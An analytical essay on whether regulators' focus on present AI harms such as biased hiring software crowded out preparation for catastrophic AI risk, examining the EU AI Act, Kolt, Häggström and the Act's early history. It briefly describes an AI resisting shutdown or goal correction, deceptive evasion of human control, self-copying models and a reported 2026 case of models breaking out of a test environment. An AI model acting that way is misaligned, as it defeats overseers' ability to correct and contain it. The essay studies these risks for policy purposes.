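# Does a focus on present AI harms crowd out preparation for catastrophic AI risk?

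## What does the crowding-out claim say?

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which dangers should come first. Some point to harms AI systems already cause, such as hiring software that marks down disabled applicants or chatbots that give people false medical advice. Others worry mainly about disasters the most capable systems could cause, up to the death of very large numbers of people. Legislators and officials have limited time, and members of each group have complained that the other's cause takes up too much of it.

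The better-known complaint, the distraction argument, is that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Several prominent statements of it date from 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of the most powerful models for six months. One reply, *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, complained that "sci-fi worries" had diverted resources from pressing problems, including security holes in chatbots already on sale. Another, DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* ("Stochastic Parrots" is an earlier paper on the risks of language models), blamed present harms on the people and companies deploying automated systems, and urged regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

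According to the crowding-out claim, which reverses this complaint, attention to present AI harms reduced preparation for catastrophic ones. In its fullest form, the claim is that regulators spent their effort on fairness, rights and consumer protection, that this focus shaped laws such as the European Union's AI Act around the ways people use AI, and that it left the dangers of the most capable models under-addressed.

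Both complaints depend on attention being scarce. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found the distraction argument largely unsupported, partly because more attention and resources for one problem need not mean less for another. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.) Anyone who uses this reply to defend people who warn of catastrophe must also accept it as a defence of people who campaign against biased software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the distraction argument as contested.

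### Present harms and catastrophic risks

Present-harm framing means treating AI policy mainly as a matter of bias, privacy, consumer protection and other harms already occurring. A typical example is a biased hiring tool, such as the one the European Commission describes in its guidance page *Employment*. The program compares CVs with job descriptions or records of past hiring and gives recruiters a ranked list. If past hiring was discriminatory, the program can repeat the pattern by ranking women or disabled candidates lower. A recruiter makes the final decision but may never look past the top five names.

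Catastrophic AI risk means the risk of mass death or lasting loss of human control, through misuse of AI or through AI acting against its makers' intent. Examples of misuse would be an amateur making a deadly pathogen with a model's guidance, or an attacker using a model to find and exploit flaws in a power grid's software. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the usual reasoning about loss of control as follows. Developers find it difficult to specify exactly what they want, so an AI may end up with a goal that is slightly or badly wrong. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running and gathers resources. It therefore has a reason to resist when people notice the mistake and try to switch it off or change its goal, and it may succeed if it is much more capable than they are.

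These worries centre on frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) includes danger in its own definition of the term. It lists four examples of capabilities that could make a model dangerous enough to meet that definition: enabling a non-expert to design and make biological or chemical weapons, spreading highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks on a new scale, and evading human control through deception.

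The two kinds of harm overlap. Misinformation and computer security appear on both camps' lists, and much of the disagreement is about which version of each problem people should work on. The reply to the pause letter, for example, described careless reliance on chatbots as a real danger and mass AI-generated propaganda as a speculative one.

### Rules about uses and rules about models

Use-based regulation applies rules according to what people use an AI system for, such as hiring or credit scoring. Model-based regulation applies rules according to properties of the model itself, such as its capabilities or the computing power used to train it. The model is the trained core of the system, to which a company adds other components, such as a chat window.

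The EU AI Act contains both kinds of rule. According to the European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025), the Commission proposed the law in 2021, and the final text appeared in July 2024. It bans a few practices outright, including certain kinds of social scoring and, except for medical or safety reasons, software that reads employees' emotions at work. A system counts as high-risk if it is a safety part of a regulated product or if its intended use is on a list covering eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, policing and border control. Providers of high-risk systems must meet a set of requirements before first making them available in the Union. Lighter disclosure duties apply to chatbots and deepfakes, and none apply to most other systems. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added a separate chapter to the Commission's proposal on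 general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Amendments in 2026 postponed parts of the law, which should take full effect in August 2028.

To see how the two kinds of rule differ, suppose a company sells a chatbot only as a recipe helper. The Act's rules on uses require the company only to make sure that users know they are talking to a machine.

A second firm then builds the same model into a tool that sorts job applications for employers. That tool is a high-risk system, although the underlying model has not changed. Once the relevant rules apply, in December 2027, its provider will have to manage risks, keep logs, control the quality of the data, allow for human oversight and register the tool in an EU database. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification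 under the list of sensitive areas depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Adding a human recruiter to the process does not by itself take the tool out of the category. But a program that helps an applicant tailor a CV to a vacancy, and shares its advice only with the applicant, falls outside the employment rules.

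Few real chatbots have only one purpose, so the recipe example is simpler than most real cases. Under the draft guidelines, the Commission would treat a chatbot as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost everything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. An employer who repurposes an ordinary chatbot to rank candidates can take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but on this reading use-based rules apply to more general-purpose products than the recipe example suggests.

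Suppose the model behind the recipe helper turns out to be good at breaking into computer networks. The recipe helper's classification stays the same, because cyberattacks are not an intended purpose of a cooking assistant and the Act defines foreseeable misuse as something outside the intended purpose. An attack using the model would not make cooking a sensitive area either, though police could pursue the attacker.

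Model-based rules start from a model's ability to attack. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models places extra duties on providers of models with systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate the model, among other things. The European Commission presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though it is reviewing that threshold. If the imaginary model is above the threshold and its developer has placed it on the market, the developer has these duties even when every customer uses the model to plan dinner.

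The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a 2025 document that sets out how providers of these models can show that they comply with the Act.

Two labels in the Act can mislead a newcomer. "High-risk" refers to a sensitive use or a safety component of a product, and has no direct connection with catastrophe. "Systemic risk" is closer to catastrophic risk, but not the same. *Recital 110*, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, mentions help with weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control and models that copy themselves, as well as harmful bias and discrimination. Providers that address systemic risk under the Act are therefore also addressing some present harms.

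Lawyers and policy researchers disagree about how far to rely on each approach. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) recommends aiming rules at uses and their effects, and using technical proxies such as training compute only sparingly. Compute is easy to count, but better data or methods can make a smaller training run produce an equally capable model, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged. The opposing argument concerns scale. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which AI agents commit 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Under rules that punish only the wrongful use, police would have 10,000 cases to investigate, and the model's developer might face no consequence. The paper still predicts that after-the-fact enforcement will remain the main way of policing illegal conduct with AI.

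Anderljung and colleagues had further reasons for applying some rules to the model. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly during development, before anyone has chosen a use. Developers cannot reliably stop users from misusing a model once it is widely available. If copies of the model spread, a regulator may have no single company to deal with.

### Three versions of the claim

The crowding-out claim bundles together statements that need different evidence. It helps to give them names.

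**The neglect version** holds that existing rules cover present harms but leave catastrophic ones largely uncovered, which anyone can check by reading the rules. Kolt (2024), a law review article, found that far fewer resources had gone to large-scale societal harms than to well-documented ones, and that European and American proposals aimed mainly at immediate risks. It listed general-purpose systems among the gaps, but it was discussing the AI Act as a proposal, and the final law has a chapter on those systems. The article's definition of large-scale harm is also broader than catastrophe as defined above, because it includes political polarisation and damage to democratic institutions.

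**The design version** of the claim is that rules built for present harms have a structure that suits frontier models badly. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) describe the basic difficulty, which is that the Act's risk categories depend on a system's purpose and a general-purpose model by definition has no specific purpose. The design version can be true even of a law that covers frontier models at length, if the law borrows triggers or deadlines from product law that come too late for a dangerous model. It also requires that concern about present harms led to the awkward structure. Gstrein and colleagues call the Act a hybrid, mostly product safety and standardisation with some protection of fundamental rights, so its structure may owe more to the way the EU regulates goods than to concern about bias. People also disagree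 about whether the structure is a fault. The reply to the 2023 pause letter recommended product safety and consumer protection as the better framework for language models, on the grounds that harms and remedies differ between a search engine and a medical application.

**The displacement version** is that more would have been done about catastrophe without the focus on present harms. This causal claim compares the actual world with one that nobody can observe. Swoboda and colleagues tested the distraction argument by taking each supposed effect of talk about existential risk and checking whether the pattern existed, whether the talk had caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on present harms. Applying this method in reverse would require showing that regulators did concentrate on present harms, that the present-harm framing was the reason, and that the time, money or political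 will would otherwise have gone to catastrophic risk.

At the last step, the neglect version of the claim can be true while the displacement version is false. Suppose a parliament spends two years on a law about hiring software and passes nothing on frontier models. The neglect version is true of that parliament. But without the hiring law, its members might have spent the two years on farm subsidies, or drafted a frontier bill and dropped it when companies objected. In either case, the hiring law displaced nothing related to catastrophic risk.

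Kolt attributes the neglect mostly to causes other than fairness campaigners. Lawmakers, like people in general, tend to overlook rare and extreme events, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to set aside whatever they cannot quantify. AI companies compete to make their systems more capable and do not bear all of the resulting harm. Kolt also reports that only about two per cent of papers at the leading AI conference concerned safety. That figure is evidence of neglect, but it gives no reason to think that work on bias displaced safety research, because Kolt contrasts it with the industry's preoccupation with capabilities.

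Work on present harms may even help prepare for catastrophic risks. Swoboda and colleagues suggest that regulating current harms could also lower the chance of an existential disaster, and Anderljung and colleagues presented frontier rules as a complement to urgent action on existing systems. In the imaginary parliament, the hiring law might create an agency whose inspectors and legal powers a later frontier law could use. But some measures do compete for a regulator's few technical staff. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of cleaning bias and toxic language out of training data, which may be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but may do nothing about a model that escapes control. Staff who work on the data have less time to prepare for such a model.

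Displacement can also occur without neglect. A legislature that regulates hiring software first might pass serious rules on frontier models three years later than it otherwise would have. Its laws would then cover catastrophic risk, and a reader would have to study the history of the negotiations to discover the delay.

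## Who makes the claim, and how does the argument run?

Kolt (2024) gives the fullest scholarly statement of the neglect version in *Algorithmic Black Swans*. The writer Nassim Taleb popularized the term "black swan" for an event that almost nobody expects, that has extreme effects, and that people find easy to explain afterwards. Kolt's examples include the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, and the question is whether AI rules prepare anyone for an event of that size.

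Kolt starts from documented harms, such as racially biased software for predicting reoffending and a medical chatbot that advised a hypothetical patient to commit suicide. Kolt writes that "far fewer resources" have gone to larger harms than to these. This is the article's most important sentence for the crowding-out claim, but its support is thin. The footnote refers to Kolt's own reading of regulatory proposals and to two articles on research priorities. It gives no budgets or staff numbers, so the case depends on Kolt's reading of the proposals.

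### Three gaps in the early rules

Kolt concentrates on three documents: the draft EU AI Act that member states' governments agreed in late 2022; the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding White House statement from October 2022; and the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) completed in January 2023 as a voluntary guide for companies. Kolt describes three gaps to show that these documents aim mainly at immediate risks.

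The first is general-purpose systems, where a fault in a widely used model can spread into every product that other companies build on it. Kolt compares this to a 2017 security breach, when one flaw in a popular software framework exposed the financial records of 143 million people. Neither American document mentions general-purpose systems. The draft Act covered them only if someone might use them for a high-risk purpose, and it gave their providers fewer duties than other providers of high-risk systems. A provider could avoid even these duties by ruling out all high-risk uses in the instructions. If another company substantially modified the system, responsibility passed to that company, which would usually have far fewer safety staff than the original developer.

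The next gap Kolt identifies is proliferation and misuse. Researchers adapted a drug-discovery model to look for poisons, and in six hours it produced 40,000 designs for chemical warfare agents. Models are also easy to copy. Kolt therefore expected safeguards like those for aircraft sales, pathogen laboratories or nuclear material, and found almost none. The American documents barely mention misuse. The draft Act mentioned it in two of its 85 articles and exempted systems built for scientific research, although a criminal can misuse a research system as easily as a commercial one.

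The remaining gap is systemic risk, which for Kolt means gradual damage to social and political institutions. (The final EU Act uses the phrase in a different sense.) For example, a social media feed might push people towards extreme views because that makes them more predictable and easier to keep clicking. The White House blueprint addresses each of its five principles to an individual "you". The draft Act banned manipulative systems, but only where they were likely to harm a particular person. Kolt thinks the draft Act's faults all come from its focus on product safety, which protects consumers one at a time.

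The reading is careful, but some of the harms it covers are not catastrophic, and the European part predates the final law. The two American documents are not binding, so they impose no federal penalties for biased hiring software or for help with chemical weapons. They are weak evidence that rules on present harms had used up the government's effort, because they contain no such rules.

Kolt does not argue this either. Kolt does not settle why the draft Act was so lenient towards general-purpose systems, but suggests careless oversight, lobbying, or a view of the risks that differed from the one common among AI safety researchers as possible reasons, and does not list concern about fairness. Kolt wants governments to deal with both kinds of risk, and says that individuals deserve strong protection from unsafe AI. Kolt recommends that governments anticipate large-scale harm, use several unrelated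 regulatory strategies at once, choose rules that still work as AI spreads, keep experimenting, and give more weight to worst cases.

In one passage, Kolt comes close to complaining about wasted effort. The blueprint and the draft Act both call for people to oversee automated decisions, and Kolt considers this prohibitively expensive once systems run quickly and on a large scale. But Kolt proposes investing in automated auditing, not moving the overseers to frontier models.

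### Does anyone make the stronger claim?

*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) describes a quarrel between two research communities. "AI ethics" here means work on bias, privacy and similar problems with existing systems, and "AI safety" means work on preventing very capable systems from escaping human control. Häggström, a mathematician who mostly sympathizes with the safety side, found that calls for the other side to step back came "overwhelmingly from the AI ethics camp", despite having expected each community to accuse the other of taking all the attention. Safety researchers complained to Häggström that ethicists wanted them to stop talking, but hardly ever about the work that ethicists do.

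The essay cites two partial exceptions. One is a 2020 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of AI safety, which Häggström treats as an occasional snide remark. The other is a remark by Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about AI risk. Hinton called the replacement of humans by more intelligent machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, but added that these "are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". He ranked the two problems but did not ask anyone to stop working on either. Häggström complains that Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the safety community, quoted the remark without its last 14 words. Without them, it does sound like a reason to neglect bias.

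Häggström's finding is based on one person's reading and conversations, and it reflects well on the community Häggström feels closest to. Some safety researchers may think that fairness work crowds out safety work but keep quiet because they need allies. Someone could also believe that a discrimination bill took up a legislature's year without wanting ethicists to be silent.

Some American policy writers come closer to the stronger claim. In 2024 Colorado passed SB 205, a law against algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of protected groups by automated decision systems. Ball (2025), in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, listed ten states considering similar laws, including California and Oklahoma, and objected that Colorado still did not know how to apply its own. After nearly a year of meetings, the people working on the Colorado law had agreed on only a handful of minor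 changes. They could not agree on when software counts as a "substantial factor" in a decision, or how much care a company must take to avoid liability. These objections are to the bills themselves and would be just as strong if nobody had proposed a law on frontier models.

In the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety Five Theses on AI*, Samuel Hammond calls most proposed AI regulations "ill-conceived or premature" but defends mandatory safety testing and disclosure for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Hammond also supports using the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the US government powers over industry for national defence, to make frontier developers disclose information. Hammond argues that even people who doubt that superintelligence is near can see the value of keeping the option open. These judgments about which rules are good do not imply that the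 bad ones displaced the good ones.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Texas Plows Ahead* criticizes TRAIGA, a Texas bill on uses of AI that resembled Colorado's law, and compares it with SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. TRAIGA would have created the more powerful regulator, a council able to issue binding standards for ethical AI development and deployment, whereas SB 1047 would have given its regulator only narrow powers to make rules. But the two states have separate legislatures and budgets, so a powerful council in Texas would not have taken staff from a regulator in California.

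Not everyone who dislikes discrimination bills supports frontier bills. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI groups Ball with critics of SB 1047 and of the RAISE Act, New York's frontier law. It defends both as far better than the average AI bill and predicts that if such laws fail, the result will probably be worse law or none. This argument is also about substitution, but it differs from the crowding-out claim because it starts with critics of frontier laws defeating them.

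The incidents of summer 2026 gave supporters of the stronger claim an obvious occasion to make it. That July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when they broke out of the test environment and into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* instead examines how well the law makes companies report such events. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office what had happened, and the commentary contrasts this with assessments that American state laws may be ill-equipped for similar cases. The example fits the crowding-out claim poorly, because the law that supposedly neglected frontier models had given Europe an office to receive the report.

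### The argument in numbered steps

Since few people have written the displacement version out in full, it helps to do so. Swoboda and colleagues provide a model in their reconstruction of the distraction argument. Their first premise lists effects that talk of existential risk supposedly has, such as more investment in AI and more influence for technology executives. Their second premise states that these effects distract from present harms. The same treatment in reverse gives:

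1. The effort that governments can put into regulating AI is limited.
2. Work on present harms took much of that effort, or fixed the form of the resulting rules.
3. Otherwise, a good part of that effort would have gone to frontier risk, or the rules would have taken a form that suited it.
4. Therefore, attention to present harms reduced preparation for catastrophic ones.

The distraction argument also rests on premise 1. A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, makes this explicit, arguing that people have only so much attention for AI, that lawyers who draft a bill to prevent extinction may leave out provisions on current harms, and that politicians' time is scarce. The premise is more accurate over short periods than long ones. A committee cannot add hours to this week, but over five years a parliament can hire advisers, create an agency or set up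 a second committee.

Premise 2 contains an "or" because a framing can matter without taking much time. Officials drafting a law might choose its basic categories in only a few weeks, and their successors might then work within those categories for years.

Premise 3 is the hardest to establish. Two things can look like cause and effect when a third caused both, and Swoboda and colleagues give an example from investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of existential risk was also growing, and they think ChatGPT explains both. Similarly, the way the EU usually regulates goods could explain why its AI law is built around uses, in which case concern about bias displaced nothing. Evidence for premise 3 has to come from elsewhere, such as proposals that negotiators dropped for lack of time or similar countries that began by regulating frontier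 models.

### Five ways it could happen

The premises leave out how effort on one problem would reduce effort on the other. This could happen in at least five ways, and each should produce different evidence.

Public attention to AI is limited because news editors have limited space and readers have limited patience for the subject. If coverage of biased software pushes out coverage of dangerous models, there should be fewer stories about catastrophe when there are more about present harms. People who have just read about a present harm should also worry less about catastrophe than people who have not. A fall in catastrophe's share of AI coverage would not be enough to show crowding out, because total coverage may have grown.

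One version of the argument is that bills on present harms compete with frontier bills for legislatures' limited session days and the few staff who understand AI. Tech Policy Press's *The Coming Year of AI Regulation in the States* describes SB 1047 as the only major attempt at frontier regulation in the American states in 2024, and predicts that most major proposals the following year will resemble Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Displacement could produce this pattern, but so could a shortage of legislators interested in frontier models. If competition for time and staff is the cause, frontier bills in a given legislature should stall in sessions when discrimination bills are using the same committee and drafting lawyers, and advance when those bills are no longer competing with them.

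**Legal design.** A law can also cause trouble by regulating frontier models with tools meant for something else. *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI*, another article by Ball, discusses impact assessments, in which companies describe in advance how a system might treat people unfairly. Ball thinks these may be sensible for a system that does one job, but make almost no sense for a model that people can use for nearly anything. Some bills also require companies to revise the assessment after each substantial modification, and Fortune (2025) quotes Ball's estimate that frontier language models undergo such changes "almost monthly". If 200 companies use one model and each must revise its assessment every month, they will write 2,400 assessments a year without having to address whether the model can help someone make a weapon.

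Kolt argues more broadly that the early proposals committed governments to untested methods with no easy way to replace them, and that other countries were already copying the European approach. Canada's draft AI law, for example, defined harm as harm to an individual. If legal design is one way a focus on present harms crowds out preparation for catastrophic risk, laws first written around uses of AI should still fit frontier models badly after amendment, and laws first written around models should not have the same faults.

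The word "safety" can refer to a toy that will not choke a child, a chatbot that does not swear, or a model that cannot help build a weapon. A minister who promises money for AI safety may have any of these in mind, and a company can report a large safety team that mostly filters offensive text. If this ambiguity crowds out preparation for catastrophic risk, budgets and staff labeled "safety" will grow while the part devoted to dangerous capabilities stays flat or shrinks. Checking this would require reading job descriptions and test reports, because the totals would look healthy. The ambiguity can also help frontier safety work if officials get money for it under a label that voters associate with protecting children.

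A law on present AI harms could hurt frontier bills by causing a political backlash. Suppose a state passes a clumsy discrimination law, small businesses complain about the cost, and legislators become hostile to AI regulation in general. A frontier bill may then fail because politicians are no longer willing to regulate AI, even though the legislature has plenty of time and staff. If this happens, we would expect opponents of frontier bills to cite bad experiences with laws on AI uses, and proposals to repeal or block AI rules to cover both kinds of law. We would also expect frontier bills to do worse in states that have had a failed discrimination law than in states that have had none.

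### An agency with 100 posts

A hypothetical example shows how much the argument depends on premise 3. An agency has 80 posts for staff who police uses of AI, such as hiring and lending, and 20 for staff who examine frontier models. A critic concludes from the staff list that present harms have taken four fifths of the agency. Whether they took those posts from frontier work depends on how many frontier posts there would be if the legislature had never cared about present harms.

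| Assumption | Frontier posts now | Frontier posts without the work on uses | Effect of the work on uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 posts are transferable | 20 | 100 | 80 fewer |
| The legislature granted the 80 only for rights work | 20 | 20 | none |
| The frontier rules could pass only as part of the wider law | 20 | 0 | 20 more |

The staff list is the same in every row, so finding out whether displacement occurred requires looking at the budget negotiations and the votes rather than counting posts.

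Real cases will probably fall between these extremes. Let *t* be the share of the 80 posts that could have gone to frontier work, and *p* the chance that the frontier rules would have passed on their own. Assuming there would be no frontier posts without the rules, the expected number in a world without the work on uses is *p* × (20 + 80*t*). The work on uses reduces frontier staff only if this number is more than 20, that is, if *p* is greater than 1 ÷ (1 + 4*t*). So *p* must be above one half if a quarter of the posts could have moved, and above one fifth if all of them could have.

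Resources are also only partly transferable. Money can move easily before anyone is hired, but an employment lawyer cannot quickly switch to testing models for hacking skills. Kolt's advice to spread AI regulation over several regulators would make transfers even harder. That would protect a small frontier office from the demands of a larger rights office, but it would also prevent the frontier office from borrowing staff in an emergency.

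### Replies

Häggström's main reply to the distraction argument is that attention to one part of a subject can increase attention to the whole, and this works equally well against the reverse argument. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about AI, 40 of them about catastrophe, and a scandal over hiring software then cuts catastrophe's share to 20 per cent. If the total stays at 100, only 20 articles are about catastrophe. If the scandal raises the total to 250, 50 are. Because the share has halved, coverage of catastrophe grows only if the total more than doubles. Häggström thinks only evidence can settle which effect is larger, and cites preliminary studies by Grunewald and Friedrich that point towards growth. Both examined how warnings of catastrophe affected concern about present harms, so they bear on the crowding-out claim only indirectly.

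Another reply is that the quarrel is really about group status. People seldom say that one cause distracts from another when the same people support both. A campaigner for cycle lanes does not usually object to a campaign for safer crossings, although the two compete for the same road budget. The complaint is more common between groups that distrust each other, because attention to one group's cause also raises its leaders' standing and makes their other opinions more respectable. Häggström's essay opens with a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that the ethics and safety communities "despise each other", which Häggström considers exaggerated but partly true.

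On this view, figures for staff or committee hours would not end the argument, because the argument is not about them. But rivalry does not explain everyone's position. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is a fantasy has a reason other than rivalry to call it a distraction, just as Ball has one to oppose discrimination bills that look unworkable. The crowding-out claim may also be true even if rivalry is why people make it.

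In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan reply that present and future harms share causes. Both helped organise the 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. One shared cause, they argue, is that developers do not know how to make AI systems behave as intended. For example, an American health system wanted software that would direct care to the patients who needed it most, and used past spending as a measure of need. Less money had gone to Black patients, so the software underestimated their needs. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal would have the same problem, with worse consequences. The other cause is competition between companies that face little accountability.

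Brauner and Chan propose measures against both present harms and catastrophic risks, including public oversight of computing power, independent audits of AI companies, human oversight of critical decisions, and more funding for safety and for research on social effects. They admit that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. An auditor who checks lending software for racial bias, for example, needs records of loans and applicants, while one who tests whether a model can copy itself to another computer needs access to the model before release and people who know how to attack it. A law can require both audits, but each needs its own funding.

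AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decision-making, rejects the idea that catastrophic risk is short of support. In its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that concern about the long-term future attracts outsized resources. They cite $336 million from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for AI safety research, and a fellowship that placed a staff member with Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. These are signs of influence, but premise 1 is about the effort of governments, and a public regulator can have hardly anyone able to test a model even when private research grants are plentiful.

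Loi and colleagues say that they take long-term risks seriously, and that work on them could in theory support work on accountability. In their view, cooperation fails because of longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. They argue that if a calculation includes almost unlimited future generations, even a 1 per cent chance of extinction outweighs any present violation of rights. They add that the 1 per cent figure is only an opinion, collected by polling experts about something that has never happened.

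Häggström accepts the longtermist argument but no longer likes to use it in public, and thinks the case for AI safety can be made without it. A 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people now alive means 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. This answers the objection about unlimited numbers but not the one about the 1 per cent. Much of the disagreement over priorities is about how far regulators should act on a probability that nobody can measure.

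AlgorithmWatch's strongest argument on this question is about institutions. Violations of human rights can weaken democracy, weak democracies cooperate badly, and countries that cannot cooperate will struggle to deal with an existential threat. Loi and colleagues present this chain as no less plausible than the usual story about AI escaping control, but they do not estimate the likelihood of any step. They want to build institutions now that can handle later threats. In the invented agency, the 80 people who police uses would be learning how to demand documents from technology companies, protect whistleblowers and win in court. If a frontier model caused a disaster, their colleagues in the other 20 posts would need those skills. But those 20 would also need to have tested the model beforehand, which the 80 could not have done for them.

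## Why was the EU AI Act first written around uses of AI?

According to the design version of the crowding-out claim, concern about present harms is to blame for how laws like the EU AI Act are structured. The Commission and its advisers published their main papers between 2018 and 2021, so readers can trace how the Act's structure developed.

In April 2018 the Commission's AI strategy was mainly about raising investment, because many people thought Europe was losing an AI race to the United States and China. The Commission was not yet planning an AI law. *The European Union's AI Act*, by Smuha and Yeung, describes the conflicting pressures on officials. Public distrust of technology companies was growing, especially after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over alleged manipulation of voters through targeted political messages. But companies warned that more law would put Europe further behind,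 and nobody in Brussels wanted to call the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, outdated in the year it took effect. So the Commission chose voluntary ethics guidelines and convened a High-Level Expert Group of 52 people to write them. Yeung was a member of the group, and Smuha coordinated it until July 2019.

### What the expert group wrote about long-term risks

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018. The draft listed five "critical concerns": identifying people without their consent, AI systems that pass for humans, the scoring of citizens, lethal autonomous weapons, and "potential longer-term concerns".

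Under the last heading, the group wrote that some scenarios might be very unlikely but still deserve attention because the harm could be very great. Its examples were artificial consciousness, machines that make and act on their own moral judgments, and a general AI that improves itself without supervision. In a footnote, the group explained that even if designers carefully built human values into a self-improving system, nothing would guarantee that the values survived as each generation built a more powerful one. This is close to the usual argument about loss of control, and it appeared in a paper for the Commission almost four years before ChatGPT was released. The group also warned readers that this part had been "highly controversial" among its members, and asked the public for comments.

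The draft received more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission, and the group presented the final guidelines in April 2019. The group shortened the section on long-term risks but kept the topic. Smuha and Yeung note that the final text still includes longer-term concerns in its list of critical concerns. *No red lines*, by Klöver and Fanta, slightly overstates the change when it reports that the section disappeared completely, apart from a footnote. But the footnote it quotes is much weaker than the draft. Superintelligence and artificial consciousness appear there as examples that some members took seriously but many others thought unrealistic.

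Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who represented European universities in the group, had worked on the section and was disappointed. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Häggström, 2019) quotes an article in which Metzinger complained that the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies "has been destroyed". Häggström had helped Metzinger draft text that the group did not use. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe* reproduces other extracts from Metzinger's article, including the charge that the guidelines "ignore long-term risks". The guidelines did mention those risks but barely addressed them. Metzinger still called the guidelines the best in the world on the subject.

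Klöver and Fanta, who interviewed members of the group, report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi wanted the section cut and threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. Of everything in the Act's early history, this comes closest to what the crowding-out claim describes, since two specialists in the ethics of AI were apparently willing to leave over a passage on runaway AI. But this is one news report, and it includes no reply from either of them. The objection it describes is that the scenarios went too far, which is a judgment about plausibility, and nobody in the article says that the space should have gone to bias instead.

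Metzinger mostly blamed industry. Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Google, Airbus and IBM and three from lobby associations, which together made up half of the 52-member group. Only four members were experts in ethics. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who worked on algorithms at the retailer Zalando, to draw up "red lines", meaning things nobody in Europe should do with AI. They held workshops and proposed several, including citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and research on autonomous weapons.

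A leaked early draft had a section of red lines, according to Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*. By December 2018 they had become "critical concerns". In slides for a European Parliament panel the following March, Metzinger (2019) reported that no non-negotiable red lines remained. Ursula Pachl of the consumer organisation BEUC also told Klöver and Fanta that industry members had played down the risks, and that the head of the lobby association Digitaleurope had got the term removed. The head of Digitaleurope declined to comment.

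This history fits the crowding-out claim badly. If present harms had crowded out long-term ones, the group should have kept its language on facial recognition and citizen scoring while cutting back its language on superintelligence. Instead it weakened both, and Metzinger, the member who complained most loudly about losing the long-term section, had also drafted the red lines on surveillance. His later accounts vary on who was responsible. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview in Forschung & Lehre, he said that business representatives above all had smothered the more serious ethical proposals. His article on machine consciousness, *Applied ethics* (2025), blames "overconfident experts and industrial lobbyists" for dismissing that topic.

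A longer section also seems unlikely to have changed much. The draft recommended keeping long-term risks in mind and spending money to reduce uncertainty about them. It proposed no duties for developers, and the guidelines were voluntary anyway. The draft's long-term examples did not include the use of a general-purpose model to plan a cyberattack or make a pathogen, which are central worries about frontier models today.

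### The White Paper

In June 2019 the same group published a less famous set of policy recommendations, in which it did call for new law. The members wanted rules graded by risk, with harm to society counted as well as harm to individuals, and a precautionary approach to AI applications with unacceptable risks. They also suggested that companies might have to assess the effects of their systems on fundamental rights and provide redress. A few weeks later Ursula von der Leyen, who was about to become president of the Commission, promised legislation on the "human and ethical implications" of AI. Smuha and Yeung think nobody will ever know whether she did so because of the recommendations.

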